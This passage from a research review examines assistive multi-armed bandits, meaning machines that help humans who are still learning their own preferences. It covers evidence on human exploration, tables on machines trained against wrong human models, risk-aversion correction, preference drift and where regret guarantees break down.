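People therefore explored least where exploring would have helped them most. A machine that forces exploration would be useful to people who behave this way. The evidence on random exploration is less clear. Random exploration seemed strong in Gershman's task, but the fitted model could hardly separate it from a weak response to value, and Witte and colleagues eventually dropped it from the model.

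People also have simpler habits, such as repeating their last choice or switching after a disappointing result. These habits resemble win-stay-lose-shift, but they influence choices less than the estimated values do, so a machine cannot infer each reward from the next choice as it can with someone who follows only that rule. Leaving these habits out of a model can make them look like curiosity or caution.

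In an ordinary bandit task, it is hard to tell whether a choice is an experiment or a mistake. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* (2026) describes a task that avoids this problem by removing the immediate reward. The two arms produce shades of colour, and in one condition people learn only at the end which colour they have to find, so no choice earns anything until then. A machine watching someone in daily life can't remove rewards this way.

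### How much people differ

*A dominant exploration-exploitation axis shapes individual differences in sequential decision-making*, a March 2026 conference poster by Abbaszadeh, Ozanick and colleagues, analysed 1,001 people playing a three-armed bandit with changing rewards and found that they differed mainly in how much they explored. *Individual differences in sequential decision-making* (2025) reached the same conclusion and reported that people who explored more tended to be younger.

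The retest by Witte and colleagues suggests that a machine could not handle such differences well by measuring each person's habits once and reusing the result. Six weeks after the first session, 175 of their participants played again. On a scale where 1 means that people kept exactly the same positions relative to each other, directed exploration scored 0.30 to 0.51, depending on the task, and the weight people gave to value scored 0.11 to 0.47. Most of the questionnaires and memory tests scored above 0.75. How often people switched arms was also more stable than the fitted strategies, at 0.56 to 0.69.

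The strategies did not carry over well between tasks either. People who sought uncertainty in Gershman's task tended to do so in Daw's, with a correlation of 0.39, but the correlations with the horizon task were below 0.2. After simplifying the models and combining all three tasks, Witte and colleagues found a stable tendency to follow value, with a correlation of 0.78 between the sessions. A machine that observes only one kind of choice could not combine tasks like this.

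This matters for the averaging strategy of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which requires a known β. In Daw's task, the average β rose from 0.15 to 0.18 per point between the two sessions. A machine that kept using the first value would overestimate every reward gap by about 20% in the second session, and the errors for individuals would often be larger.

### Machines trained for the wrong human

Chan and colleagues directly measured how much reward is lost when the machine has the wrong model of the human, though only with simulated humans. They trained one machine for each type of human in the assistive bandit, then paired every machine with every type. Each row of the table is a machine, and each column shows how much it changed one human's total reward over 50 rounds. For scale, the best of the four arms gave an average reward of 0.8 per round, so a player who knew it from the start would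 get about 40. The last column is the unweighted average over the five learners.

| Machine trained for | Epsilon-greedy human | Win-stay-lose-shift human | Thompson-sampling human | Upper-credible-limit human | Gittins-index human | Noisily optimal human | Average of the five learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +0.94 | +0.33 | +1.76 | −1.09 | +0.24 | +0.81 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | +3.75 | +0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | +1.17 | +0.47 |
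| Thompson sampling | −2.18 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +2.51 | −0.77 | +1.24 | +0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | −2.20 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +2.43 | −0.85 | +1.28 | −0.02 |
| Gittins index | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | +0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 | −0.76 |
| Noisily optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | +1.28 | −1.50 | +1.46 | −1.27 |

In 20 of these pairings, the machine correctly assumed that the human was learning but was wrong about how. It helped in nine and did harm in 11, but in 16 it did better than the machine that assumed the human was noisily optimal. Knowing that the human is learning is therefore useful even if the machine is wrong about how, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will help.

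The machine trained for an epsilon-greedy human was the safest choice. It helped all four learners who had room to improve, and even the noisily optimal human gained slightly. Chan and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps training with a human who explores little and sometimes makes mistakes teaches the machine to explore on its own and not to read too much into one suggestion. The machine trained for the near-optimal Gittins learner reduced the reward of everyone except the upper-credible-limit learner. It may have learned to infer precise information from suggestions, even though other learners' suggestions don't contain it.

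Small differences in the table mean little, because the training was imperfect. The Thompson-sampling, upper-credible-limit and Gittins learners all did slightly better with a machine trained for another type of learner than with one trained for their own type.

None of the simulated humans exactly matches the people in the laboratory. The closest is probably the upper-credible-limit learner, which applies Boltzmann noise to its estimates, although it also adds a bonus for uncertainty that Daw and colleagues did not find. Five of the six machines helped this learner, including the one that modeled the human as noisily optimal. If real people are as noisy as this simulation, a wrong model may harm them less than one would expect from the averages. However, the result comes from a single noise setting.

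### Correcting for risk aversion

In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) also gave the simulated human a well-known bias. This human uses upper confidence bounds but distorts what it sees, as in prospect theory from psychology. Losses count twice as much as gains, differences between large amounts seem smaller than they are, and small probabilities seem larger.

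The machine observes which category of reward each pull brings, but not what the category is worth to the human. It is given the exact form and size of the distortions, searches for values that would explain the human's past choices under them, and then removes the distortions. Koller and colleagues ran 300 trials of 300 rounds with two arms.

| Average total reward | Risky arm better | Safe arm better |
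|---|---|---|
| Unbiased player alone | 100.4 | 155.9 |
| Risk-averse human alone | 82.0 | 161.4 |
| Risk-averse human with the machine | 84.1 | 159.2 |

Even though the machine knew the bias exactly, it closed only about 12% of the gap between the biased and the unbiased player when the risky arm was better, and the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, the bias happened to help the human, and the machine's correction caused a small but statistically significant drop in reward.

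The study also has to assume that risk aversion is a mistake. If a person simply dislikes risk, the machine is overruling a preference. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, we can't tell from the person's choices alone whether risk aversion is a mistake or a preference.

### When the preference itself changes

In the assistive bandit, the human's opinion of an arm changes but the arm's average reward stays fixed. Real people's preferences can change too. Someone may tire of a restaurant after the tenth visit, or come to love a kind of music they disliked at first.

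Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether preferences stay fixed over half an hour. They paid online workers to read 50 comics from five series and rate each one from 1 to 9, and analysed the 316 people who passed the attention checks. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, and another group of 38 saw ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups saw the same comics, so if preferences were fixed, their average ratings should have been about the same.

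The group that saw the five series in rotation rated all of them higher. The difference was 0.57 points for the liberal political comics, 0.45 for the conservative ones and 0.29 for the family series, but it was not significant for the other two. People who did not read comics every day liked the rotation better, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, while daily readers preferred the blocks.

The evidence is weaker than the reported intervals suggest. Liu and colleagues calculated them by resampling single ratings, which treats one person's ratings as independent even though some people rate everything highly. The finding about daily readers comes from only 33 people. Boredom with the whole task could also explain part of the difference, because when series are shown in blocks, readers are already tired when they rate the last one. But this boredom would also mislead a bandit algorithm, because the reward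 would still depend on when it recommended the series.

Other groups in the study received recommendations from standard bandit algorithms that had access to their ratings. The gains were small. The total rating over 50 comics was 324 with both explore-then-commit and upper confidence bounds, compared with 319 for people who chose for themselves and 317 for the fixed rotation. The total with epsilon-greedy was only 308, yet 80% of its users felt that the comics had captured their preferences well, a higher share than for any other algorithm. Liu and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory.

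The algorithms saw ratings, so the study tests whether preferences stay fixed, not whether a machine can infer them from choices. But the 74 people who chose for themselves also rated what they read, so their data could show whether a machine that saw only their choices would have inferred their ratings correctly.

### Which guarantees fail

Suppose series A is worth 0.6 to a reader who has just read something else, but only 0.3 if they have just read A. Series B is always worth 0.4. Reading only A earns 0.3 per round, reading only B earns 0.4, and alternating between them earns 0.5 on average.

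Ordinary regret compares the machine with the best single arm, which is B. A machine that settles on B has no further regret by this measure, but over 10,000 rounds it earns 1,000 less than it would by alternating. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the benchmark should be an adaptive policy.

The methods that learn from choices have the same difficulty. A reader who knows their own tastes will alternate and earn 0.5. A machine that watches them, then takes over and always picks the series they chose more often, earns at most 0.4. The finite-regret result for copying a human who chooses well assumes that one arm is best in every round, which is not true here.

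Forced exploration can mislead the human as well. If the machine normally shows B and tries A only occasionally, A is always fresh and earns 0.6. The human concludes that A is better and asks for it, but its value drops once the machine shows it regularly. Proposition 2 of Chan and colleagues relies on the observed averages approaching a true value that does not depend on the schedule, and A has no such value.

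The inverse bandit approach would mistake boredom for learning. A reader who gives up a favourite series because they are tired of it looks the same as one who has discovered that it is worse than an alternative. Offering the series again after a break could help tell the two apart, but a machine that only watches cannot do this.

The menu results of Cai, Gupta and their colleagues assume one fixed set of weights. They allow for some bad choices, but the regret bound grows with the total value lost through those choices. If the weights change permanently halfway through, no single set fits both halves, so the total loss can grow with the number of rounds, and the bound is then no longer useful.

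Changes in preference are easier to handle when the machine doesn't cause them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantees for assistance games could cover someone who wants different food in winter, but not someone whose tastes change in response to what the machine serves.

When the machine's suggestions change a person's preferences, it may be unclear what regret should measure. Suppose a listener values jazz at 0.4 and pop at 0.6, but would value jazz at 0.7 after hearing it 100 times. Measured by the listener's original tastes, a machine that plays only jazz adds 0.2 to regret every round, but if the measure follows their tastes as they change, it adds no further regret once they have heard jazz 100 times. The listener's choices reveal both sets of tastes but don't determine which to use when measuring regret.

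Liu and colleagues list several earlier bandit models in which rewards change. In some, an arm's reward rises or falls steadily with the number of pulls, and in others it depends on the time since the last pull. In all of these models, the machine sees the rewards. A machine that sees only choices would have to infer both how the human's preference changes and how the human explores from those same choices.

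### Chan's reassessment and the theory of 2026

In 2026, Lawrence Chan still thought the central idea of the assistive bandit was right. People often can't tell what they like by introspection and have to try it, as with durian or coriander, and a machine that ignores this can stop them from finding out. But Chan worried that the setting might be too simple to be interesting. The project had begun with a more general problem, and the team narrowed it to bandits after reviewers objected that most of the experiments were on bandits anyway. Chan thought this removed much of what had made the problem worth studying.

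Chan also thought that even a small application with data from real people would have improved the paper more than most of its theorems did. The paper trained neural networks on simulated humans, which avoided the difficulty of modelling human learning explicitly. Developers had meanwhile turned to a cruder method, training reward models on human comparisons, which doesn't represent the human's uncertainty about their own preferences. Chan concluded that almost nobody in AI safety had built on the paper, and that formal models of this kind had not been very fruitful.

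The last point now looks too pessimistic. In 2026, Abdel Sadek, Petriconi and Ananthakrishnan, each with colleagues, proved new theorems about machines that watch or help a human who is learning. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a machine that helped real people in a large assistance game.

The practical criticism still holds, because the new theorems either depend on facts about the human that are hard to obtain or require the human to follow a prescribed algorithm. Laidlaw's participants knew which house they wanted, so they were not learning their preferences.

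Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because someone who compares two answers from a language model has both in front of them and doesn't need to remember or imagine either. Reading two jokes is enough to judge which is funnier. But someone asked which of two diets to follow is judging options they haven't tried, and the reward model will learn their guesses as if they were preferences.
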